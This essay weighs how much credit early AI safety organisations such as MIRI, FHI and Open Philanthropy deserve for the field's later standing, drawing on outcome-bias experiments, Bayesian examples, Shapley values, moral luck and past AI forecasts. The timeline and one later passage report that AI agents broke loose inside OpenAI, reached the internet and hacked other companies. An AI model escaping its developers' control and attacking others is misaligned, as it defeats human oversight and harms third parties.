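# How much credit early AI safety strategy deserves for the field's later standing

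## The claim of vindication and the bias it may contain

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Between 2000 and 2022, a few organisations tried to build a working field around that risk. They paid researchers, trained students, published books and looked for allies in universities and companies. This work is called field-building. Most scientists and officials took little notice. In November 2022, the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI systems then improved faster than most experts had predicted, and the dangers these organisations had described became a mainstream concern.

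Many writers now treat the early choices about AI safety strategy as vindicated, and they may be right. But rapid progress in AI might have raised the standing of almost anyone who had been worrying about it in public, whatever their strategy. People are also poor judges of past decisions when they already know the outcome.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It worked mostly on the theory of how people could build a machine much more capable than themselves and still have it act as they intended. Yudkowsky's essays also attracted much of what became the rationalist community, a loose network of people who met through blogs about clear thinking.

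The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. It gave researchers a place to study existential risk within a university. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to a wide audience.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied money. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It shared the outlook of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

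| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and others found the institute that later becomes MIRI |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy starts funding AI safety; OpenAI opens in December |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction risk from AI; Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
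| 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish a bestseller on extinction by AI; Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | AI agents from OpenAI hack other companies; heads of AI companies suggest slowing down |

### Who makes the claim

The vindication claim is that later events show the early AI safety strategy to have been right. An early version dates from November 2023, when effective altruism was deeply unpopular. One of its main donors, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had turned out to be a fraud, and OpenAI's board, which included people close to the movement, had just fired the company's chief executive and then rehired him. The blogger Scott Alexander responded with *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), which lists the movement's achievements. One of the eleven entries on AI is "Founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it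 from nothing". Alexander adds that hundreds of people have since endorsed the field, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Bill Gates.

Alexander lists an achievement if effective altruists either paid for it or did the work, and he admits to grouping effective altruism, rationalism and "AI doomerism" together. This rule is generous, since a project counts in full even if it would have gone ahead with someone else's money. He is stricter about the campaigns that freed about 800 million hens from cages, claiming credit for only half because some of the campaigning groups had no tie to the movement. He makes no such reduction for the founding of AI safety.

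Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, made a narrower claim in March 2026. He writes in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", starting in 2015, "seven years before the launch of ChatGPT". He presents this under the heading of early bets that compound. He acknowledges that the grants felt "highly speculative" at the time, that several of the best grantees looked unpromising at first, and that he had doubted whether the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He does share the credit for another success, a malaria vaccine whose late-stage trials the organisation supported. He says in a footnote that a colleague who helped invent the vaccine as a graduate student deserves far more credit than the funding does.

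A month later, Dylan Matthews published *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), in which he calls a judgment he made in 2015 obviously wrong. Then a journalist, he had attended an effective altruism conference and written in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. He remembers meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. They bet their careers on AI mattering, and Matthews writes that the bet "paid off more than I could have possibly imagined". He now trusts the community that made such predictions "much, much more".

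The boldest wording comes from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman. The summary of Bregman (2026), *Yes, you should panic about AI*, says that a small group of experts has been saying insane things about AI for ten years, and that "For ten years, they've been proven right." Bregman had once thought young researchers who devoted themselves to rogue AI were wasting their talent. The body of his essay is more careful. He grants the sceptics one point, and says only that the "crazy people" were right about AI capabilities.

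The accounts of early success come largely from people with reasons to remember the bets that succeeded. Berger leads the funder whose early grants he praises, and his letter also invites readers to apply for jobs and describes a drive to win new donors. Matthews discloses that he works for the same organisation. His job is in its programme on economic growth and housing, not in AI, but he thanks Claire Zabel, who leads its planning for very fast AI progress, for comments on a draft. By his own account, Alexander holds no such post, but he says outright that protecting the movement is both his first priority and his hundredth. These interests don't make the claim false, and Matthews is arguing against his own earlier view, which people seldom enjoy doing.

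### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is judging a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. A result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. So to isolate the bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, before giving them the result.

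In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another, placed far from the first in the questionnaire. Although the students were told to judge the thinking behind the decision, they rated it 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

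Across seven such pairs, success raised ratings by 0.70 of a point. One pair, about a worthless diagnostic test, showed no effect. Almost half of the paired ratings were equal, and many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the bias. Near the end, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had all shown the bias.

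Some of the later experiments bear on AI safety more closely than the surgery does. In one, people judged choices between gambles, such as $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, after learning what the rejected option would have paid. They rated the decision higher when the rejected option had turned out badly and lower when it had turned out well. In another, people predicted a physician's future competence after being told that someone else had performed the operation and that the physician had known only the facts on the page. They still predicted greater competence when the outcome was good, even if they agreed that the outcome was irrelevant. Some subjects in this research defended judging by outcomes by treating luck as a trait. One wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

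Twenty people is a small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Each participant saw only one version, which is closer to life, where nobody sees the same decision end both ways. The gap, measured in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers), was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. By convention, 0.8 is large. Both figures were higher than in 1988, when they were 0.53 and 0.21, though the change of design makes the comparison loose.

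| Who decided on surgery | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, heart (1988) | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, heart (1988) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, liver (1988) | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient, liver (1988) | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician, heart (2023) | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, heart (2023) | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Most of the online participants saw nothing wrong with considering the result when rating a decision. Only 44 said that the result probably or definitely should not count, and they too rated the successful decision higher, with an average of 1.71 compared with 0.96 for the failed one. The replication covers a single scenario, so it gives little evidence about how the size of the effect varies across kinds of decisions.

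People usually bring up outcome bias to defend the unlucky, like a doctor in court after a reasonable operation went wrong. But the bias also gives people more praise than their decisions deserve when they succeed by luck. The surgery ratings cannot show this by themselves, because neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the gap between 1.81 and 0.45 might be all undeserved blame. Baron and Hershey's last experiment provides the missing comparison, since it measured trust before and after participants learned the result.

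In one experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a classmate choose gambles for them, at prices ranging from a $5 reward to a $5 fee. They then read that the classmate had chosen twice, once from an ordinary deck of cards and once from a "mystery deck" of unknown mix, with a red card paying $20 to both of them. Of the 56 students who read that both cards were red, 18 became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read that both cards were black, and so paid nothing, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other students' willingness did not change.

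Anyone could have checked that the trust was misplaced. In half of the versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching is a mistake after a red card, because a red card is evidence that the deck holds many more, but it is sensible after a black one. So the classmate who lost had chosen better than the one who won. Trust still rose after the wins, by 13 to 1, and fell after the losses, by 12 to 3.

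Aiyer and colleagues also found that participants held the decision maker more responsible for a success than for a failure, with average ratings of 6.01 and 5.51 out of 7. The researchers had expected the opposite. If this carries over to other fields, people who like an outcome will tend to overrate both how wise the decision makers were and how much they contributed to it.

These findings do not apply straightforwardly to AI safety. The students knew that the operation killed 8% of patients. Nobody in 2015 could put a comparable figure on the chance that AI would advance as it did, so the advance is some evidence of who had reasoned well, and a reader who thinks better of Yudkowsky or Olah because of it is not necessarily making a mistake. The experiments establish a general tendency but cannot show that a particular essay is biased. Still, the resemblance is uncomfortable in places. Matthews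 reports a change in trust, and the subjects' trust also changed with the cards. He judges his own choice of 2015 by how well the rejected option did, much as the subjects judged the gambles, although Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions. He also says that he does not remember everyone he met at that conference, and the three people he names all became prominent. People there whose bets failed would be harder to recall, but a fair estimate of how good the bet was would have to include them.

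### Three things that "vindicated" can mean

Matthews writes that he failed to take seriously a technology that did not yet exist, and that those who did "were able to do incredibly impactful work because of that". He is claiming that their forecast was right, that what they did with it was good, and that the forecast made their work possible. Each claim needs its own evidence, and being right about one is only weak evidence for the others.

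Later events have most plainly confirmed the forecast that AI would soon become very capable. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that typical claims in this community combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go, and in his title he credits the community with getting the direction right. The early organisations also warned that powerful AI could end in disaster, but a decade of rising capabilities has tested that warning far less than the forecast.

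Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time. An accurate forecast does not guarantee a good decision. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj (2026) replied to Matthews that people who correctly foresaw dangerous AI went on to help invent the training method that made chatbots useful, to work out how predictably language models improve with size, and to found Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable systems. On that view, their foresight was real but made things worse. A good decision can also look bad in hindsight. Funding research to guard against a danger that has a one-in-twenty chance of arriving may be an excellent use of money, even though it will look like waste nineteen times in twenty.

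Credit also depends on causation. The causal contribution of a choice is how much it helped to produce a later result. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a second funder was ready to pay for the same research centre, the first funder's causal contribution was large but its counterfactual impact was small. Someone who forecasts a flood and moves uphill early has forecast and decided well, but did not persuade the neighbours who follow a week later because their homes have flooded. Capability progress, meaning growth in what AI systems can do, whoever causes it, may likewise have led others to adopt the community's concerns. Some of Matthews's readers accepted that the community had been right about the pace of AI but doubted that its work had changed very much. henryaj concedes the same uncertainty about the harm he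 describes, since all of it might have happened anyway.

Alexander's rule of counting whatever the movement funded or did establishes that the movement made some causal contribution, but not what would have happened without it. The same is true of Berger's word "jumpstarted", although it suggests that the field would not have started otherwise.

### Standing, and the charge that it measures the wrong thing

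Supporters and opponents dispute why the field's standing has risen since ChatGPT, but they agree that it has risen on all four measures: public attention, people and money, weight with governments, and influence inside AI companies. The essayist Venkatesh Rao, who started blogging around 2006, at about the same time as the rationalists, thinks little of effective altruism's promise to solve AI safety. Yet his *EA Safety* (2026) describes the rationalists' growth from a single blog into a "powerhouse institutional landscape" that he can no longer safely ignore.

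Yudkowsky and Soares's book became an instant bestseller in September 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. The worry has also spread well beyond people whose jobs depend on it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical safety research between 2024 and 2025. Alexander's 2023 list already included help in setting up Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a complaint in Politico that effective altruists had "taken over Washington", two seats on OpenAI's board and a part in founding Anthropic.

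Little of that list concerns whether AI has become safer, as one critic noticed at once. He classed eight of the eleven AI entries as gains in power or influence, including the board seats, Anthropic, the Washington lobbying, the British taskforce, the cooperation with companies on testing, and the founding of the field. The only exceptions were the technical advances and the shift in public opinion. He argued that for someone who fears that a well-intentioned movement can do harm once it holds power, many of these entries count as concerns rather than successes.

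The critic was answering a reader who had sorted the same eleven entries and found three that described merely holding power. The reader argued that founding a field means creating something, and that Karl Marx founded communism but cannot be in an influential position because he is dead. The reader added that Hinton, Bengio and the others had endorsed the proposition that AI is dangerous, not the movement or anyone in it. The critic partly conceded the point about wording, but replied that many people endorse the movement as well as the proposition, and that a list of eminent names is mostly a way of borrowing their authority.

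The defender is right that founding a field is a different kind of achievement from winning a board seat, and Alexander may fairly list it. But the critic's main point stands, because an endorsement by Hinton does not make any AI system safer until somebody acts on it. Another defence is that influence is all anyone could have measured so far, since there was no disaster to prevent while AI was too weak to cause one. That was a good answer in 2023, but it is weaker now. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. By then the field had more money, fame and political influence than ever. The incidents do not prove that its influence was useless, since they might have been worse without it, but they do show that the field's standing can rise while people lose control of AI systems.

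A harsher form of the objection holds that the influence ran the other way. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to oppose them, and too willing to hand the future to AI. Alexander gives a partial answer in his reply to cynics who see the warnings as a sales trick. He points out that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. This rebuts the idea that they invented the danger to sell a product, but it does not answer Williams's complaint, which is about how closeness affects people who were sincere from the start.

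## What a good result can show about a decision

Baron and Hershey told their subjects everything the decision maker knew, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. They sort the information about a decision into three classes: what only the decision maker knew at the time, what only the judge knows now (usually including the result), and what both know. When the decision maker knew much that the judge doesn't, the result is a clue to that missing information. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly.

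In 1992 the same two psychologists, with Hershey as first author, devoted an article to this defence of judging by results, *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Justified?* They argued that the outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" when the decision maker has, or ought to have, more information than the person judging the decision. In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) uses this point against other legal scholars, who often call a jury biased if it infers from an accident what the defendant must have known.

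Sanchirico illustrates the reasoning with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, the other holds 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which one is used. The experimenter draws a ball from the chosen urn, shows it only to a first group, and puts it back. A second group should put the chance that this ball was red at 50%. The experimenter then draws another ball in front of everyone, and it is red. The second group should now think it 75% likely that the chosen urn is the mostly red one, and should raise its estimate that the first ball was red to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The second ball had no effect on the first, but it is evidence about the urn they both came from. In the same way, an accident is evidence that a product was dangerous, and therefore that its manufacturer had reason to know.

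A good result helps a judge assess a decision only if the decision maker was in a position to know more than the judge and is now unable or unwilling to reveal all of it. The early AI safety organisations only partly met the first condition. They had thought about advanced AI for longer than their critics, but they had no private information about the future. They barely met the second, because they published their reasoning at great length. Sanchirico describes the outcome as a proxy for what the decision maker knew, which adds nothing if the judge can find that out by other means, and anyone can read the arguments of 2014 to assess how good they were. Still, most readers cannot tell a good argument about an unprecedented technology from a merely clever one, so the result remains useful to them.

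Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's case rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because rain wets the street, a wet street means rain. The objection has some force, because even if good decisions usually turn out well, a particular success doesn't show that the decision was good if poor decisions usually turn out well too. Similarly, a wet street is evidence of rain only to the extent that streets stay dry without it. Anyone judging a decision by its result therefore has to ask how often a poor decision would have led to the same result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the answer matters.

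### Success on a rising tide

Suppose a reader thinks a strategy is as likely to have been good as poor, and then learns that it succeeded. As an invented example, take 100 good strategies and 100 poor ones at a time when outside events help almost everyone. If 90 of the good strategies and 70 of the poor ones succeed, good strategies account for 90 of the 160 successes, so success raises the probability that a strategy was good from 50% to only 56%. If there is no outside help, and 30 of the good strategies and 5 of the poor ones succeed, good strategies account for 30 of the 35 successes, so the probability rises to 86%.

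| Chance of success if the strategy was good | Chance of success if it was poor | Probability that it was good, after a success | Probability that it was good, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the first column to the second, which is 9 to 7 in the top row and 6 to 1 in the bottom row. A sceptic who starts at 20% instead of 50% ends at 24% using the top row and 60% using the bottom row.

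When events help nearly everyone, a failure is stronger evidence about a decision than a success. An organisation that lost ground while AI boomed would reveal more about its choices than one that gained. Results from before the boom are also stronger evidence than later ones, since the boom cannot explain them.

AI did advance quickly, so the top row is closer to the situation of the early AI safety organisations, though nobody knows the true figures. The example concerns only the rise in their standing. Their forecast of rapid progress is a separate matter, and the progress that followed supports it. The example also assumes that good judgment makes success at least somewhat more likely, which some critics of the early organisations would dispute.

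People have to estimate these chances after the fact, when hindsight bias distorts their estimates. This error is related to outcome bias, which distorts the rating of a decision even when everyone agrees on the odds. In a 1975 experiment that Sanchirico recounts, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave five groups the background to a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also told four of the groups how it ended, giving each a different ending, and each tended to rate the ending it was given as more likely than the other groups did.

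With AI, hindsight bias and outcome bias may have opposite effects. A reader who now feels, because of hindsight bias, that anyone could have seen ChatGPT coming will think the early believers unremarkable, whereas outcome bias makes them look wiser than they were. Removing one bias would not necessarily improve the verdict. Sanchirico points out that if juries give outcomes less weight than they deserve, hindsight bias may accidentally correct for this.

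### Dividing the credit

Even if we were sure that the early strategy was good, we would not know how much it achieved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that field-building alone would have produced 10 units of standing, capability progress alone 40, and the two together 100. The combined total is more than 50 because each made the other more effective. For example, new AI systems might have alarmed people, and the field had researchers and arguments ready when those people came looking for them.

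The most familiar way to assign credit is to remove one contributor and see how much is lost. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the amount lost is the contributor's counterfactual impact. Suppose the field's standing is 100 with both field-building and capability progress, 40 without field-building, and 10 without capability progress. The method then credits field-building with 60 and capability progress with 90, which adds up to 150 when there are only 100 units to share. The total is too high because 50 of the units exist only when both contributors are present, so removing either one destroys all 50, and the method counts them twice.

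The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides credit for a shared result among its contributors without counting any of it twice. Each contributor's share is what they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Field-building adds | Capability progress adds |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building first | 10 | 90 |
| Capability progress first | 60 | 40 |
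| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 65 |

Each contributor gets credit for what it would have produced alone plus half of the shared fifty. The orders are used only to calculate an average and don't represent the historical sequence, so field-building gets no extra credit for having come first.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended the Shapley value as a rule for dividing credit to effective altruists, who usually reason in counterfactuals. Counterfactual credits can add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and neither gets any credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Sempere presents it as the only rule under which the credits add up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, the order of arrival makes no difference, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing.

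Early AI safety may resemble the case of Newton and Leibniz more than the first example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that field-building alone would have produced 40 units of standing, capability progress alone 90, and both together still 100. ChatGPT would then have frightened people almost as much without the earlier field-building. The but-for credits are now 10 for field-building and 60 for capability progress, which leaves 30 units unassigned. The Shapley values are 25 and 75. Field-building therefore gets a quarter of the credit by Shapley value, even though only a tenth of the standing would have been lost without it. A defender and a critic of the early organisations could agree on every fact in this case and still give figures that differ by a factor of two and a half.

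The Shapley value has its own weakness, because it depends on who counts as one contributor. In Sempere's example, a small charity sends reminders that bring another 500,000 people to a vaccination campaign in an Indian state. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as a single contributor, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them indispensable.

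The same thing happens to field-building. Suppose, in the first set of numbers, that capability progress is split into chip makers, cloud companies, academic researchers and AI companies, each of them necessary for it. Field-building then adds 60 units only when it joins after all four, which happens in one order out of five, and otherwise adds 10. Its share drops from 35 to 20. If capability progress is instead counted as one cause and field-building is split into three indispensable organisations, their combined share rises to 47.5. In both cases, only the way of counting the causes has changed. The but-for credit of field-building as a whole stays at 60, which is an advantage of the simpler method. Both methods also treat field-building and capability progress as separate, although some early advocates of AI safety helped to cause the progress.

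The two methods answer different questions, so neither is the correct one for every purpose. The but-for figure measures how much standing would have been missing if nobody had built the field. A donor needs it to decide whether similar work is worth funding under similar conditions. The Shapley value divides a fixed total so that no claims overlap, which is useful when ten organisations each report what they achieved and a reader wants to add the reports up.

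Sempere goes further and argues that people should use Shapley values to choose what to do. Suppose that Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both try to maximize their counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project, since each can claim all 15 units, and they will produce 15 in total instead of 20. If they use Shapley values, each gets only 7.5 for the joint project, so both will fund separate projects and produce 20. This works as long as both are still free to choose. If Bob has already paid his half and cannot get it back, Alice adds 15 units by joining him and only 10 by funding a separate project. Her Shapley value is still higher for the separate project, so she would do more good by maximizing her counterfactual impact once Bob's choice is fixed.

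None of these figures measures how good the decision was. With the first set of numbers, a funder who in 2015 gave rapid progress a one in ten chance should have expected field-building to add 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 units. Whether the funder spent the money well depends on how those 15 units compared with the other things it could have bought, not on the 60 units that field-building turned out to add.

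### Credit for time gained

Measuring standing in a single year can make early work look either indispensable or worthless, depending on the year. Suppose that without field-building the field would have had 40 units of standing in 2023 instead of 100, but would have caught up steadily and reached 100 in 2026. The counterfactual impact is 60 units in 2023 and zero in 2026. The early work brought a result forward, which neither figure describes well. A fairer measure adds up the gap over the years it lasted. In this example, the total is half of 60 times 3, or 90 unit-years, where one unit-year is one extra unit of standing for one year.

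According to *Superintelligence 29*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats an intellectual discovery in the book's last chapter as moving the arrival of information to an earlier date. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, an earlier answer makes little difference, and later people or machines will be better equipped to find it. An earlier answer may matter a great deal for questions about AI safety, because the answer is needed before the machines are built. The guide adds that a full account would also include what it calls replaceability, meaning that if one person solves a problem early, the person who would have solved it later does something else instead.

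This measure also changes how much credit Newton deserves for calculus. He worked out his version about ten years before Leibniz, but Leibniz published first, so Newton's head start did little to bring calculus to the world sooner.

Bringing a result forward earns less credit than producing the whole result, though supporters of the early organisations sometimes write as if they were owed all of it. Credit for the time gained can still be substantial, since three extra years of research could be worth more than the following ten if the crucial decisions about AI fall within those three. An early start can also have lasting effects, because the people who arrive first may choose the field's vocabulary, train the next generation and take posts that later arrivals would have filled differently. Critics who say the same result would have happened anyway therefore have to say when and in what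 form.

### One hit among many grants

Open Philanthropy never expected most of its bets to succeed. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, said at a research event it held in San Francisco that much of its work was "hits-based giving" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). *How many hits does hits-based giving get* (Wildeford, 2016) describes this as accepting that 90% of grants will have no impact, as long as the rest have enough to make the whole project worthwhile. Wildeford proposed a study to count the hits so far and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

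A funder that expects nine in ten of its grants to fail doesn't deserve blame for one failure. The same reasoning limits how much praise it deserves for a success. Suppose a skilled funder succeeds with 10% of its grants and a careless one with 5%, and each makes 50 grants. The skilled funder has a 99.5% chance of at least one success, but the careless one has a 92% chance. If a funder is equally likely to be skilled or careless, learning that it has had at least one success raises the probability that it is skilled from 50% to only 52%.

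A grant that the judge picks at random is much better evidence. If it is a hit, the probability rises to 67%. That figure doesn't apply to a famous success, because nobody picks one at random.

The whole portfolio is even more informative, and it can reverse the verdict. If the judge checks all 50 grants and finds five hits, the probability that the funder is skilled rises to 74%, but if the judge finds exactly one, it falls to 12%. A success that was weak evidence of skill on its own becomes evidence against the funder once the 49 failures are counted. Baron and Hershey pointed out in 1988 that people can learn about unknown odds from results, but only over a series of similar decisions.

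A real portfolio is harder to judge than this one for two reasons. First, the calculation treats the grants as independent. Fifty grants to AI safety groups are not independent, because rapid progress in AI helps all of them, and a funder with fifty such hits may in effect have won one large bet. A fair test would have to include grants in fields that no such boom has helped. Second, the calculation counts hits without weighing them. Under a hits-based policy, a single success may be worth more than everything else combined, so the portfolio's value depends mostly on the counterfactual impact of the largest hit, which is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Any grants that did harm also reduce that value, but a simple count would record them only as misses.

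### Whether praise may depend on luck

All of this assumes that we should exclude luck when judging a decision. Some philosophers doubt that we can, at least when assigning praise and blame. Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, and Thomas Nagel replied in the same symposium.

Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to live on a tropical island because he believes he can become a great artist. He cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argues that if anything can justify the choice, only success can, so the painter has to wait to find out whether he was justified. Even if he succeeds, his family may have no reason to forgive him.

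Only some kinds of luck count in this argument. If the painter injures himself on the voyage and can never paint again, his project fails without showing that he was wrong about himself. Williams calls this kind of luck extrinsic to the project. Luck is intrinsic when the failure does show that he was wrong, as it would if he arrived, painted for years and turned out to have no talent. The distinction fits the early AI safety organisations fairly well. If AI research had stalled in 2015, they would have resembled the injured painter, and nobody would have learned whether their plans were any good. A boom that made everybody who had worried about AI look important is also extrinsic, just as a sudden fashion for tropical scenes could make the painter rich without proving that he could paint. So even a reader who accepts Williams's view has to ask whether the organisations succeeded through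 the quality of their own work.

Most people agree that nobody deserves praise or blame for what they could not control, but Nagel shows that they seldom follow this principle. In one of his examples, two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement, and one of them kills a pedestrian who happens to be there. They drove equally badly, but most people blame the one who killed someone far more. Nagel sees the same pattern in political decisions. If the American Revolution had failed bloodily and brought on harsher rule, he writes, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what their compatriots suffered. He offers no solution, since people who discounted everything due to luck, including character and circumstances, would have almost nothing left to judge.

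One reply is that people blame the second driver more because they seldom know exactly how reckless a driver was, and a death is a clue. This applies Hershey and Baron's defence of judging by outcomes to morals. It explains many ordinary judgments, but not Nagel's case, because Nagel stipulates that the two drivers are equally reckless. Baron and Hershey mention another reason, which is that punishing people in proportion to the damage may set a clearer precedent for others, even when everyone knows what the offender knew. That reason supports a rule about punishment, and they separate it from the question of how well somebody decided.

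Michael Zimmerman's reply in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) preserves more of both intuitions. He argues that the driver who kills is responsible for more things than the other driver, including a death, but is not more blameworthy. Similarly, how much someone achieved is distinct from how much praise they deserve, though admirers of the early AI safety organisations tend to conflate the two. If two funders made equally well-judged grants in 2015, one to a group that flourished and the other to a group that folded within a year, the first funder helped to bring about more. The people who benefited may owe that funder more thanks, but both funders deserve the same praise for their judgment.

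## Being right about AI progress

People around MIRI and Open Philanthropy expected powerful AI when most scientists did not. Those who say their strategy was vindicated usually start from this forecast and argue that the strategy deserves trust too. The forecast is easier to check than the strategy because many of the forecasters wrote down what they expected and when they expected it.

### What they predicted

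Yudkowsky has the longest record, and the early part of it is poor. Garfinkel (2022) collected the failures in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", meaning that a few programmers with modest computers would find a deep insight and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself and soon surpass everyone. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks Hanson came closer, because AI companies have since relied on enormous quantities of both. But Hanson had also praised an approach to AI that now looks like a dead end.

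Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked his examples and expects a full review to be kinder. He later added that he chose them as they came to mind, picking beliefs that seemed to guide each stage of Yudkowsky's career. But the mistakes were not trivial. By Garfinkel's account, fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

An AI safety researcher replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. Garfinkel answered that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and that one way to be early is to be too confident. Both are right, but about different readers. Yudkowsky was worth reading in 2005 for someone who wanted to know which neglected ideas deserved attention, but a reader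 in 2022 who wanted to know whether the chance of extinction was 5% or 99% had much less reason to adopt his figure.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy produced the community's most elaborate forecast in 2020, estimating when transformative AI would arrive. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her method, called biological anchors, started with a guess at how much computation it would take to train such a system, based on biological quantities such as the computing done by a human brain, or by all animals over the course of evolution. She then estimated how fast the computation available to AI developers was growing, and how fast better algorithms were reducing the amount needed. Finally, she estimated the year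 when developers would have enough computation, with a median of about 2050.

That now looks much too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that most parts of the estimate had held up. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computation, and Cotra came close on how much they would spend and how quickly hardware would get cheaper. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Combined with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to project that effective computation, the amount available adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If both rates stayed constant, growth that would take 30 years at her rate would take about 16 at the real one.

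Cotra based the 30% mostly on a single paper about how much computation researchers needed to match an image-recognition program from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this figure because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress on a general one. In fact, researchers had more room to improve on the hard tasks at the frontier. She warned readers that she had "done very little research" on this part.

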